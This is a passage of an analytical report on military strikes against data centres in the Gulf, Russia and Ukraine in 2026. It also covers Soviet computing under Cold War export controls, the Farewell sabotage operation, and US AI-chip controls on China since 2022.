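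The threats continued in October during a lull in the fighting. Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian security official, warned that American-linked data centres and AI facilities across the Gulf could be targets if the war resumed. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* reports that two other officials told Reuters Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea communications cables and prevent their repair. Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so the effect outside the region might be small, but cloud customers in the region need such links to move their data abroad, as many did after March.

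Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says Iran makes these threats so that Gulf governments and American executives will press President Trump to avoid another war. If he is right, close commercial ties between the United States and the Gulf have given Iran something to threaten. These ties do not restrain Iran in the way Nye described, because Iran has little share in this business.

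Iran resumed its attacks on Gulf countries in November. Arab News' *Bahrain says Iran struck civilian industrial facility, sparking fire* describes several attacks on Bahrain that month and a fire at an industrial site, but mentions no data centre. Jarnecki and Sylvia had predicted in March that other countries would follow Iran in attacking data centres, and by October Russia and Ukraine were striking each other's.

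### Building AI in the Gulf after the strikes

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, nearly five times as much as the Abilene site now needs. The first phase will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

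In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, relied on six unnamed people, four of whom said the country would now probably spread the data centres over several locations. Officials were also considering underground buildings, with the most sensitive military data inside mountains, and planners were adding missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment to the design.

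G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a decision. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the changes as the collapse of the project, which goes well beyond the Reuters report it cites. Sources in that report expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection.

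Tehran Times is more convincing when it says that dispersal is expensive, since every site needs its own guards, cooling and backup power. If the UAE divided the campus into five equal sites, it would lose only 20% of the capacity if an attack disabled one. But it would have five places to defend, and Iranian attacks were already using up the Gulf states' interceptors. Distance also makes it harder to train one large model across all the sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Distance matters less for running finished models, and the project's backers have promoted the campus largely as a way to provide fast service to almost half the world's population.

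The UAE's reported plan closely resembles Mazarr's advice on protecting data centres. The worry behind MAIM, that fortifying data centres might alarm a rival, hardly applies here, because Iran shows no sign of fearing an Emirati superintelligence. Iran threatens the campus because American companies are building it in a country that hosts American troops, so leaving the buildings unprotected would not reassure it.

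Investors in Gulf data centres also have to consider insurance, because ordinary property policies usually exclude war. Owners need separate cover for war damage, and insurers can raise its price quickly when fighting starts. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the cost of insuring data centres in the region is rising.

At invented rates of 0.1% and 1% of its value, insuring the whole $30 billion first phase would cost $30 million or $300 million a year. If the owners write off the $30 billion evenly over six years, they already bear $5 billion a year, so the higher premium would add 6%, which they could probably afford. Finding enough insurers willing to risk billions of dollars on one site near an air base may be harder. Spreading the facilities across several sites would help, because no single attack could then destroy everything, but the owners or the government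 might still have to carry much of the risk.

Customers may be harder to keep than insurers. Martin argues that customers can reasonably ask for assurances that such disruptions will not happen again, which neither AWS nor its competitors in the region can give. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, had still not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI says it is making good progress with the UAE, and the delay may have causes other than the war. The region still has the cheap energy and state investment funds that attracted the companies.

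## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centres, 2026

On 23 September 2026, six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Russia began attacking data centres in Ukraine. Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on five data centres in Russia. Two of these housed the supercomputers that Yandex, often called Russia's Google, uses to train AI models. These strikes have come closer than any other attack to testing how losing compute affects AI development.

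### Russia's strikes in September

One of the first strikes destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a company that registers domain names and hosts websites. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in Scientific American that only about one client in 20 suffered, because MiroHost had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, says the company had in effect doubled its capacity to prepare for an attack.

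By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, and hit some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). A drone struck a site of the telecoms company Datagroup in a business district of Kyiv, killing four people in the area. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that the attacks cut off about 100,000 households from the internet. More companies began moving their data abroad. A Ukrainian official expected only local disruption because many separate providers run the country's networks. The foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, was more worried that people would not receive warnings of incoming missiles and drones.

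### Ukraine's strikes in October

Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the dates of the five Ukrainian strikes.

| Date | Owner and place | What the site did | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Cloud services, two supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga region | Cloud services | Partial shutdown |
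| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Cloud services, one supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | AI and data centre of Russia's largest bank | Damage undisclosed, no outage according to the bank |
| 18 October | VK, near St Petersburg | Social network VKontakte | Partial loss of service |

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes Sberbank's Balakovo site as still under construction, which may be why Sberbank avoided an outage. At Sasovo, Ukraine may not have been aiming at the data centre, which stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies defence companies. Meduza reported that day that the intended target was unclear. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days make an accident much less likely.

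Sasovo and Vladimir lost all service, and the effects reached well beyond Yandex's own products. People in dozens of Russian cities, and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, could not order taxis or use banking services, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Russian commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex said little about the extent of the damage, but João's *The Internet Brief #1*, a newsletter from the internet data company IPinfo, reports that the share of Yandex Cloud addresses responding to IPinfo's checks fell to about 30% of normal. After the strike near St Petersburg, the share on one of VK's networks fell to about two thirds. These figures don't show whether the servers that stopped responding were broken or had only lost power.

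João also examined a popular chart that appeared to show Russian bot traffic halving after the strikes. It mostly showed traffic from Yandex's crawler, which collects web pages for its search engine. The chart therefore does not support Zelensky's suggestion that the strikes reduced bot activity on social media.

The strikes are useful evidence of how a state responds when its data centres are attacked. Ukraine hit the same kind of target 15 days after Russia's first strike, and Zelensky described this as answering in kind. An unnamed official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia it could do the same. The strikes are weaker evidence of whether a state would attack to stop a rival from building dominant AI, because neither government was trying to do that.

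Both sides have a weak legal case. Russia's defence ministry says the Ukrainian data centres process and transmit intelligence for the armed forces. That may be true of some, but a general claim about a group of commercial sites does not show that Russia verified each target. Ukraine cannot justify its strikes as retaliation alone, because Additional Protocol I, which both countries have ratified, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. It would need evidence that the Russian sites served the military, for example by storing military secrets or running military AI tools, as the legal scholar Kubo Mačák suggests in *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the Politico report. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks these attacks probably broke international law. His analysis of the Gulf strikes reached a similar view of Iran's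 case.

### Recovery without repair

On 29 October Yandex said that users and businesses could again reach all its services, though its engineers were still restoring some functions, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026). That was three weeks after the first strike, whereas Amazon's region in Bahrain was still closed after half a year. Yandex recovered by moving its work to other sites. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the company had switched key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find more. Yandex has not announced when the damaged buildings will reopen. Most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years.

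Yandex had run drills for the loss of one data centre, but it lost all or part of three in four days. Fortune counts six Yandex data centres, and other press reports count five. The sixth may be a site in Finland that Yandex's foreign business, now called Nebius, kept when the company split in 2024. That would leave five in Russia.

The spare capacity Yandex would have needed depends on how many sites it had. A company with five equal data centres can survive the loss of one by building 25% more capacity than it uses. To survive the loss of three, it needs 150% more, because the remaining two have to carry the whole load. With six sites, it needs 20% more to survive the loss of one and 100% more to survive the loss of three. Yandex's actual shortfall was smaller than these figures imply because Kaluga kept partly working, but a company that prepares for one accident is still far from ready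 for a campaign of attacks.

Some Yandex Cloud customers had stored their backups there too. One of them, Alexander Savitsky, could therefore not restore his dating app, which has 8,000 users, elsewhere. MiroHost, by contrast, had arranged copies for its clients.

### What happened to the supercomputers

Yandex built its three supercomputers around Nvidia A100 accelerators and put them into service in 2020 and 2021. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) gives their results on Linpack, a standard speed test for supercomputers. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026) gives their rankings in the June 2026 edition of Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

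| Supercomputer | Location before the strikes | Linpack speed | World rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 21.53 petaflops | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 16.02 petaflops | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 12.81 petaflops | 161 |

There are two conflicting accounts of their condition. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (ua.news, 2026) summarises the bleaker one, an investigation by T-invariant, an independent Russian science news outlet. Yandex cooled its halls with air drawn directly from outside. According to T-invariant, this air carried soot and other products of the fires into the server racks, where they caused widespread short circuits. It estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and that replacing damaged A100s would take years. It described all three supercomputers as shut down indefinitely and said work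 had halted on Yandex's language model, YandexGPT, and its AI assistant, Alice.

On 26 October, Yandex's press service told Российская газета that the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026). The company said it had removed all three and was setting them up at separate sites, where they would again support its services and train language models. It did not say when they would restart.

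Yandex knows more than anyone else about the state of its machines, but it has reasons to play down the damage. Its shares fell after the first strikes, and admitting a heavy loss would confirm to Ukraine that the attacks had worked. It waited 18 days after the Sasovo strike to say that the supercomputers were intact. T-invariant had less reason to distort its findings but, like other outsiders, could not inspect the racks. In mid-October Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity policy researcher, told Politico that nobody really knew how large the damage was. He inferred that it was considerable because two of the data centres were still out of action.

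The accounts may conflict less than they seem. Soot could have ruined many of the ordinary servers in the same buildings without damaging the supercomputers, or Yandex may count a dirty machine as undamaged if it works after cleaning. The decision to move the supercomputers suggests that Yandex thinks they are worth saving and that their old halls are unusable or unsafe. Restarting them within a few weeks would make Yandex's account much more credible, while several more months without news of a restart would favour T-invariant's.

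Even by its own account, Yandex lost some computing time to the strikes. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, so by 26 October the two supercomputers at Sasovo had been idle for at least 18 days and the one at Vladimir for at least 15.

### How far Russian AI fell back

Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". T-invariant warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. Martin sees little effect on the global race. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and notes that Russia had lost many of its engineers and its access to advanced chips after invading Ukraine in 2022.

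The size of the machines supports Martin's view. The three supercomputers together reach about 50 petaflops on Linpack. An A100 typically performs around 13 trillion calculations per second on that test, which implies nearly 3,900 accelerators. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 at AI work, so the three machines amount to some 1,200 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene has more than 800 times as much compute. Destroying all three would have made little difference to the compute available to AI developers worldwide.

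The loss would be more serious for Russia, and Martin agrees that the strikes will probably set back its AI work further. The three supercomputers were the highest-ranked Russian machines on the Top500 list when they joined it in 2021, though the list covers only machines whose owners submit results. If T-invariant is right about the cleaning and Russian AI made no progress for half a year, a lag of three to five years would grow by a tenth to a sixth. The real effect would be smaller, since Sberbank and others also train models, and Russian companies can adapt Chinese open-weight models with far less compute than training one from scratch.

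Klimarev and Martin made their assessments before Yandex said that the supercomputers had survived. If that is true, the strikes delayed some training runs and probably diverted engineers to emergency work, but did not destroy much AI compute.

Yandex's finances do not settle the question either. On 29 October it withdrew its 2026 forecasts of about 20% revenue growth and 350 billion roubles in adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The company said it was still assessing the damage. But revenue had grown by only 16% in the first nine months of the year and 12% in the third quarter, all before the strikes. Even without them, Yandex would have needed a very strong fourth quarter to reach its revenue forecast, so the withdrawal is not a reliable measure of the drones' effect.

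### How isolation made the loss worse

Sanctions make damaged accelerators much harder to replace for Yandex than for Amazon. The United States and its allies bar the sale of such chips to Russia, and Shakirov says Yandex would have to import most of its replacement equipment while demand is high everywhere. Money is a much smaller obstacle. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 1,200 H100s would cost $36 million, a small part of Yandex's third-quarter adjusted net profit of 46 billion roubles. Smugglers could probably supply some chips, but buying enough matching ones for a large training cluster is harder than buying a few hundred for ordinary use.

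Export controls could prevent Russia from replacing AI accelerators destroyed in a strike, much as Iraq struggled to replace the reactor it lost in the raid on Osirak. If Yandex's supercomputers did survive, however, the strikes have not yet tested whether the controls can make such a loss permanent.

Yandex says it does not plan to increase its capital spending this year because it had already invested in reserve capacity (72news.ru, *Яндекс объявил финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года*, 2026). It also denied reports that the damaged sites were uninsured. The decision not to raise spending may show that its preparations worked, but it may also reflect how little suitable equipment a sanctioned company can buy at short notice.

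Data localisation also made backups harder. The Associated Press contrasts Russia with Ukraine, which limited the effect of Russian attacks by keeping important data on servers in allied European countries. Ukraine also restricted where government data could go before the invasion, but it relaxed those rules in 2022. The Associated Press says Russian policy requires all data to stay in the country, but the best-known Russian law on the subject, in force since 2015, is narrower. It requires companies to keep their databases of Russian citizens' personal data in Russia, though this covers much of what a bank, a taxi service or a search company needs to operate.

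The law is only part of the explanation. Russia is so large that a company can obey the law and still keep a copy of its data thousands of kilometres from the front, but the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit are all within about 350 km of Moscow. Yandex had commercial reasons to build there, close to most of its users and staff. Repealing the law would not have given it much choice abroad either, because most large Western cloud companies no longer take on Russian customers. Ukraine could spread its data across several countries because friendly countries nearby had plenty of data centres.

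Localisation therefore does the most harm to small countries, where every site may be within range of the same weapons, and to countries, such as Russia, that cannot rent capacity from their neighbours. Russia adopted these rules partly to keep foreign governments from reading its data or cutting off its services. Western companies did leave in 2022, so that protection is real, but the rules also left Russian data concentrated in places that Ukraine could reach.

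### Protection and its cost

Russia's Digital Development Ministry has drawn up recommendations for protecting data centres and began circulating them on 21 October, according to TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026). The recommendations classify sites as strategic, economic or corporate. The suggested measures include nets, camouflage, signal jammers, and blast shields for servers, power supplies and cooling. The ministry also proposes putting some data centres underground.

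Roman Chustuzian of the Russian investment company KAMA FLOW estimates that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5–10% to the cost of a data centre. He compares this with losing 87% of the centre's value and months of work in an attack. By these figures, protection that always worked would pay for itself if the chance of a successful attack over the site's lifetime were above about 6–11%, or 11–23% if it prevented only half the damage. His estimate does not include building underground, which would cost far more.

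Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became commonplace. Strikes hit at least 16 data centres between March and 18 October: three Amazon sites in the Gulf, five sites in Russia and those of at least eight companies in Ukraine, assuming that each of these companies had its own site. The total is probably higher, because the Ukrainian figure covers only the first two weeks of Russia's campaign. Russian and Ukrainian owners now clearly face enough risk to justify spending 10% more, but an owner in Indiana does not, unless a much larger war begins.

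It is unclear how well the measures work. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute says operators can put screens around exposed generators and ventilation equipment and use nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can give some warning of approaching drones, but in most countries companies may not jam them or shoot them down without official permission. Air defence would have to stop the drones, and Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Russia does not have enough of it to cover such a big country.

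Olshansky doubts that anyone can physically protect a data centre in a war zone without burying it deep underground, which he considers unrealistic. He prefers two copies to one well-defended copy. This suited MiroHost, whose clients mostly needed their websites to stay online. An AI developer would need a second set of accelerators to continue a large training run after an attack, and accelerators usually cost far more than the building that houses them. Protecting existing chips may be the only affordable choice for a company like Yandex, which mostly cannot buy more.

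## Soviet computing under Western export controls

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments limited what the Soviet bloc, and later its successor states, could buy, including computers. The Soviet Union and its allies developed a largely separate computer industry, which fell years behind the American one. How much the embargo contributed to that lag is still disputed.

### CoCom and its limits on computers

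The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France. Eight more, among them West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1979, the members probably never put their agreement in writing. CoCom's decisions were not legally binding, so they had to be unanimous.

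CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with possible military uses, which included computers. A company that wanted to sell a banned computer needed its government to ask CoCom for an exception. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider these requests, and a single objection could stop a sale. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Computers made up at least half the value of approved exceptions every year from 1973 to 1977. Companies had little reason to apply for sales they expected CoCom to block, so the low rejection rate does not show that the controls were weak.

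CoCom restricted computer exports by performance. *Duping the Soviets* (1996), by Gus Weiss, describes a study of computer exports that he led for President Nixon. In March 1974 Nixon followed its advice and allowed sales of moderately more powerful machines, but banned the largest ones, which could help to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He also restricted sales of the technology for making computers. CoCom later defined its ceiling as a "processing data rate", roughly how many million bits a processor could handle per second. In July 1984 the members raised the ceiling by half, to 48. According to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, the new limit probably allowed some models of IBM's 4300 family, while Digital Equipment's VAX 11/782 could stay on the banned list. Without such increases, the ban would gradually have spread to ordinary office machines.

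The allies' commercial interests also influenced the rules. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington kept Britain in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers to the East, while strictly controlling sales of faster ones.

### From original designs to copies of IBM

Soviet engineers started only a little behind the West. Seymour Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) dates the first Soviet stored-program electronic computer, the MESM, to 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC. It was the first in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

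Soviet planners at the time wanted computers mainly for scientific calculation, but American companies that already sold cash registers and punch-card machines discovered a much larger market in business record-keeping. IBM built more than 14,000 computers of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorised successor in about 15 years. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that the Soviet Union made 5,200 digital computers between 1955 and 1969, and the United States about 90,000.

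By the early 1960s Soviet planners also wanted to use computers to process economic data. They needed a family of compatible models, so that an office could move to a larger one without rewriting its programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to the work, and the factory in Penza probably built no more than 1,000 machines. IBM announced its System/360 family at about the same time and had made over 35,000 by 1970.

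The Soviet Union therefore decided to copy IBM, though the date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked it about ten years earlier, while the official history gives December 1969. That month, the Soviet Union agreed to build the machines with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. Some participants wanted their own design out of national pride. East Germany, which was already copying IBM, argued for the System/360, and the huge stock of existing IBM programs helped decide the choice in its favor. The resulting machines were called the Unified System (ES EVM), or Ryad.

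*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), which Goodman wrote with N. C. Davis, describes the Ryad family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's. Goodman clarified a year later that the new computers obeyed the same instructions as IBM's, so they could run IBM programs, but their makers had not reproduced the original circuits part by part. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), technical documents from IBM, many of them openly available, helped more than captured or purchased machines. Copying saved little time, since adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The commands were still in English, so some Soviet operators had to use English dictionaries.

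### How far behind

Goodman's dates show that the early Soviet lag started at two years, for stored-program computers, and grew. The M-220, a transistorised M-20, appeared in late 1964, six years after the first large American commercial computer with transistors. Medium-sized Soviet computers first successfully used integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, in 1972–73, about seven years after an American company first used them on a large scale.

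Later estimates come mostly from American intelligence. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives separate figures for different kinds of equipment, and its *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a 1983 assessment that focuses on military technology. The figures of 11 and 15 years in the table's first and third rows follow from the dates of the American models the CIA used for comparison.

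| Assessment | What it covered | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1971 | Data-processing computer possible by 1975 with Western help | 11 years |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA, 1980 | Forecast for general-purpose computers in the late 1980s | Roughly 15 years |
| CIA, 1983 | Some vital areas of computing | Up to 15 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Internal memory | At least 3 years |
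| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | Over 10 years |

These figures cover different equipment, so they do not form a single trend. The 1985 report compares the dates when each country first delivered an equivalent civilian product, so a small Soviet batch counts as much as American mass production. The CIA thought that including volume and quality would add at least several years to the Soviet lag. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between 100 and 1,000 times smaller.

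A lag in years can also hide the difference in performance. If the best computers double in power every two years, a country seven years behind has machines about 11 times weaker than the leader's, and a country ten years behind has machines 32 times weaker. The CIA's analysts agreed that Soviet engineers were making progress, but the United States and Japan were moving faster.

### The embargo and the other causes

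In 1971 the CIA reported that Western export controls had so far denied the Soviet Union the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits and precise circuit boards. Soviet buyers had repeatedly tried to purchase whole factories to make them. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in the controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

The Polish ES-1032, which used chips of the SN-74 type, a Texas Instruments design, was almost as fast as the Soviet ES-1033 but needed little more than half the power and two thirds of the floor space. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* attributes the difference to the ES-1032's better components, since the two computers shared an architecture. Polish engineering may also have helped, and the comparison does not explain why Soviet chips were worse.

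ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom essentially worked. That is a fair judgement of its ability to keep equipment from the Soviet bloc, but a lack of equipment only partly explains why Soviet computing lagged. In 1985 the CIA gave nine reasons for the lag, and the embargo was not among them. Factories put quotas ahead of quality, managers gained little by taking risks, and secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work. Officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information. The CIA may have taken the embargo for granted, since it expected a Western-built factory to narrow a particular gap at least temporarily.

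A Japanese company built a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make a type of computer memory, and handed it over in December 1976. In its first 18 months, the plant produced less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, while the Japanese equipment was sound. The company itself stopped making this type of memory in 1976.

Soviet customers also struggled to use the computers they had. Goodman cites an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that ran its ES-1020 for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. The computer overheated because the room had no air conditioning, a problem that Western export controls are unlikely to have caused. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union.

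The Soviet Union's isolation was partly its own choice. It restricted its specialists' travel and used fewer legal sources of Western knowledge than it could have. East Germany and Hungary faced the same embargo and had planned economies too, but their specialists had more contact with the West, and their computer industries were in some ways more sophisticated than the Soviet one. This suggests that contact with the West mattered in addition to access to equipment.

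Copying IBM is a less convincing explanation for the Soviet lag. It committed Soviet engineers to following another company's designs, which is why the CIA expected the lag to grow. But the lag was already large when they began copying, and their own Ural-10 had failed. Goodman points out that Japanese companies followed the same policy more successfully than anyone else. Copying was therefore not enough to hold back an industry that had competition, demanding customers and access to Western suppliers.

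Historians cannot say how many years of the Soviet lag each cause accounts for. CoCom started before the MESM was running, so they have no earlier period of Soviet computing without controls to compare. The causes also made each other worse. Poor factories increased the need for foreign equipment but could not improve without it, and small production runs gave them fewer chances to find and correct faults. The Soviet Union would probably have fallen behind even under free trade, and the embargo probably added most to the lag in chips and the largest computers.

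### The Farewell dossier

Soviet spies stole some of what the country could not buy or make. In 1970 the KGB created Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, hoped that trade would tie the Soviet Union to the world economy and make relations more stable, but the spies exploited the contacts it created. According to Weiss, about a third of the 100 members of one Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

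In 1981 France told President Reagan that it had a source inside the directorate. Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, was an engineer who evaluated the stolen material and had photographed some 4,000 KGB documents. Weiss attributes his spying to ideology. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) adds that a contact in French counter-espionage had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. The documents named more than 200 officers, showed that these officers had obtained between two thirds and three quarters of what Moscow had requested, and listed what it still wanted.

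Weiss, by then on the National Security Council staff, met CIA director William Casey in January 1982 and proposed that the CIA let Soviet spies obtain the products on this list, but in versions that would seem genuine and fail later. Casey agreed, and American companies helped prepare the goods. Weiss writes that altered chips entered Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The allies also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which broke up the collection network in Europe.

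Weiss had inside knowledge of the operation, but he was judging his own idea. He calls it a great success without giving figures for lost production or repair times. The expulsions may have hurt Soviet technology collection more than the faulty goods did.

### The pipeline story

Thomas Reed, another member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, that altered software had caused an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in the summer of 1982, and that it was the largest non-nuclear blast ever seen from space. Many later histories of cyberwar repeat this account as fact.

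| | Weiss's account | Reed's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Military equipment, a gas pipeline, chemical plants, a tractor factory | Siberian gas pipeline |
| Means | Altered chips, turbines and plans | Altered control software |
| Loss | Some disrupted output, amount unknown | Explosion of about three kilotons |
| Recovery | Unknown | Unknown |
| Soviet response | None, because the operation stayed secret | None known |

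No satellite image, Soviet document or press report from 1982 has confirmed Reed's explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the Tyumen region, said in 2004 that the only comparable accident there in 1982 was smaller, and he blamed it on poor construction, though a former KGB officer has reasons to deny a successful attack. Weiss mentions the turbines but no software or explosion, though he may have had to leave out secrets. The timing is also tight, since Weiss made his proposal only about half a year before the supposed blast. The journalist Alex French investigated the operation at length, and *the secret history of cold war* (2020), a notice of his article, calls it "murky on close examination". Reed's claim is too poorly supported to serve as evidence of what sabotage can achieve.

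### Distrust as a weapon

Weiss expected the operation to work even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then suspect everything their spies had collected and might reject good designs along with bad ones. An attacker can cause this kind of harm by altering only a few products. Suppose that one stolen chip in 100 is faulty and that testing a chip thoroughly costs a tenth of its price. Testing every chip would cost ten times the price of the faulty ones and could still miss a well-hidden fault.

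A state in this position has a strong reason to make its own parts, even if they are more expensive or less capable. The same suspicion can extend to goods it buys legally, so the saboteur's exporters may lose customers. Chinese officials, for example, suspect hidden backdoors in American AI chips. Known sabotage makes a buyer wary of everything the rival sells, including goods that export controls don't list.

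The Soviet case does not show whether distrust alone can make a country self-sufficient. If Weiss is right that Moscow never discovered the altered products, they gave it no reason to stop relying on Western technology. It also had few good alternatives, since its own factories could not yet make reliable substitutes. A country with a stronger chip industry could more easily do without its rival's products.

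## American chip controls and China's countermeasures since 2022

When the United States began restricting China's supply of advanced chips in 2022, China was better placed to withstand an embargo than the Soviet Union had been. It already made simpler chips in large numbers, it refined most of the world's gallium and rare earths, and its internet companies were among Nvidia's best customers. The United States has revised its rules nearly every year since, and China has restricted some of its own exports. By late 2026 both governments were limiting what Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia.

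### Chips designed to fit under the limits

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI accelerators and many tools for making advanced chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published by the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the aim was to slow China's military modernisation, partly by limiting the AI models it could train to help design weapons.

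The rule relied on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. An accelerator needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

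Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the links between chips slowed to 400 GB/s. The slower links hampered large training runs, but each H800 computed as fast as an H100, and DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip then needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lower TPP limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, while the density test spared older chips. Some chips below these limits still needed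 a faster kind of licence, for example if their TPP reached 2,400 or their density reached 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was below both figures, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
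| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Free | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Free | Free |

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the sudden start of the 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Those buyers then had about a year to buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as useful as the banned chips. CoCom's ceiling on computer speed had a similar weakness, since manufacturers can see from any published limit what they may still sell.

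The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers abroad, and the US government took three years to act on that.

### Memory, other countries and the H20

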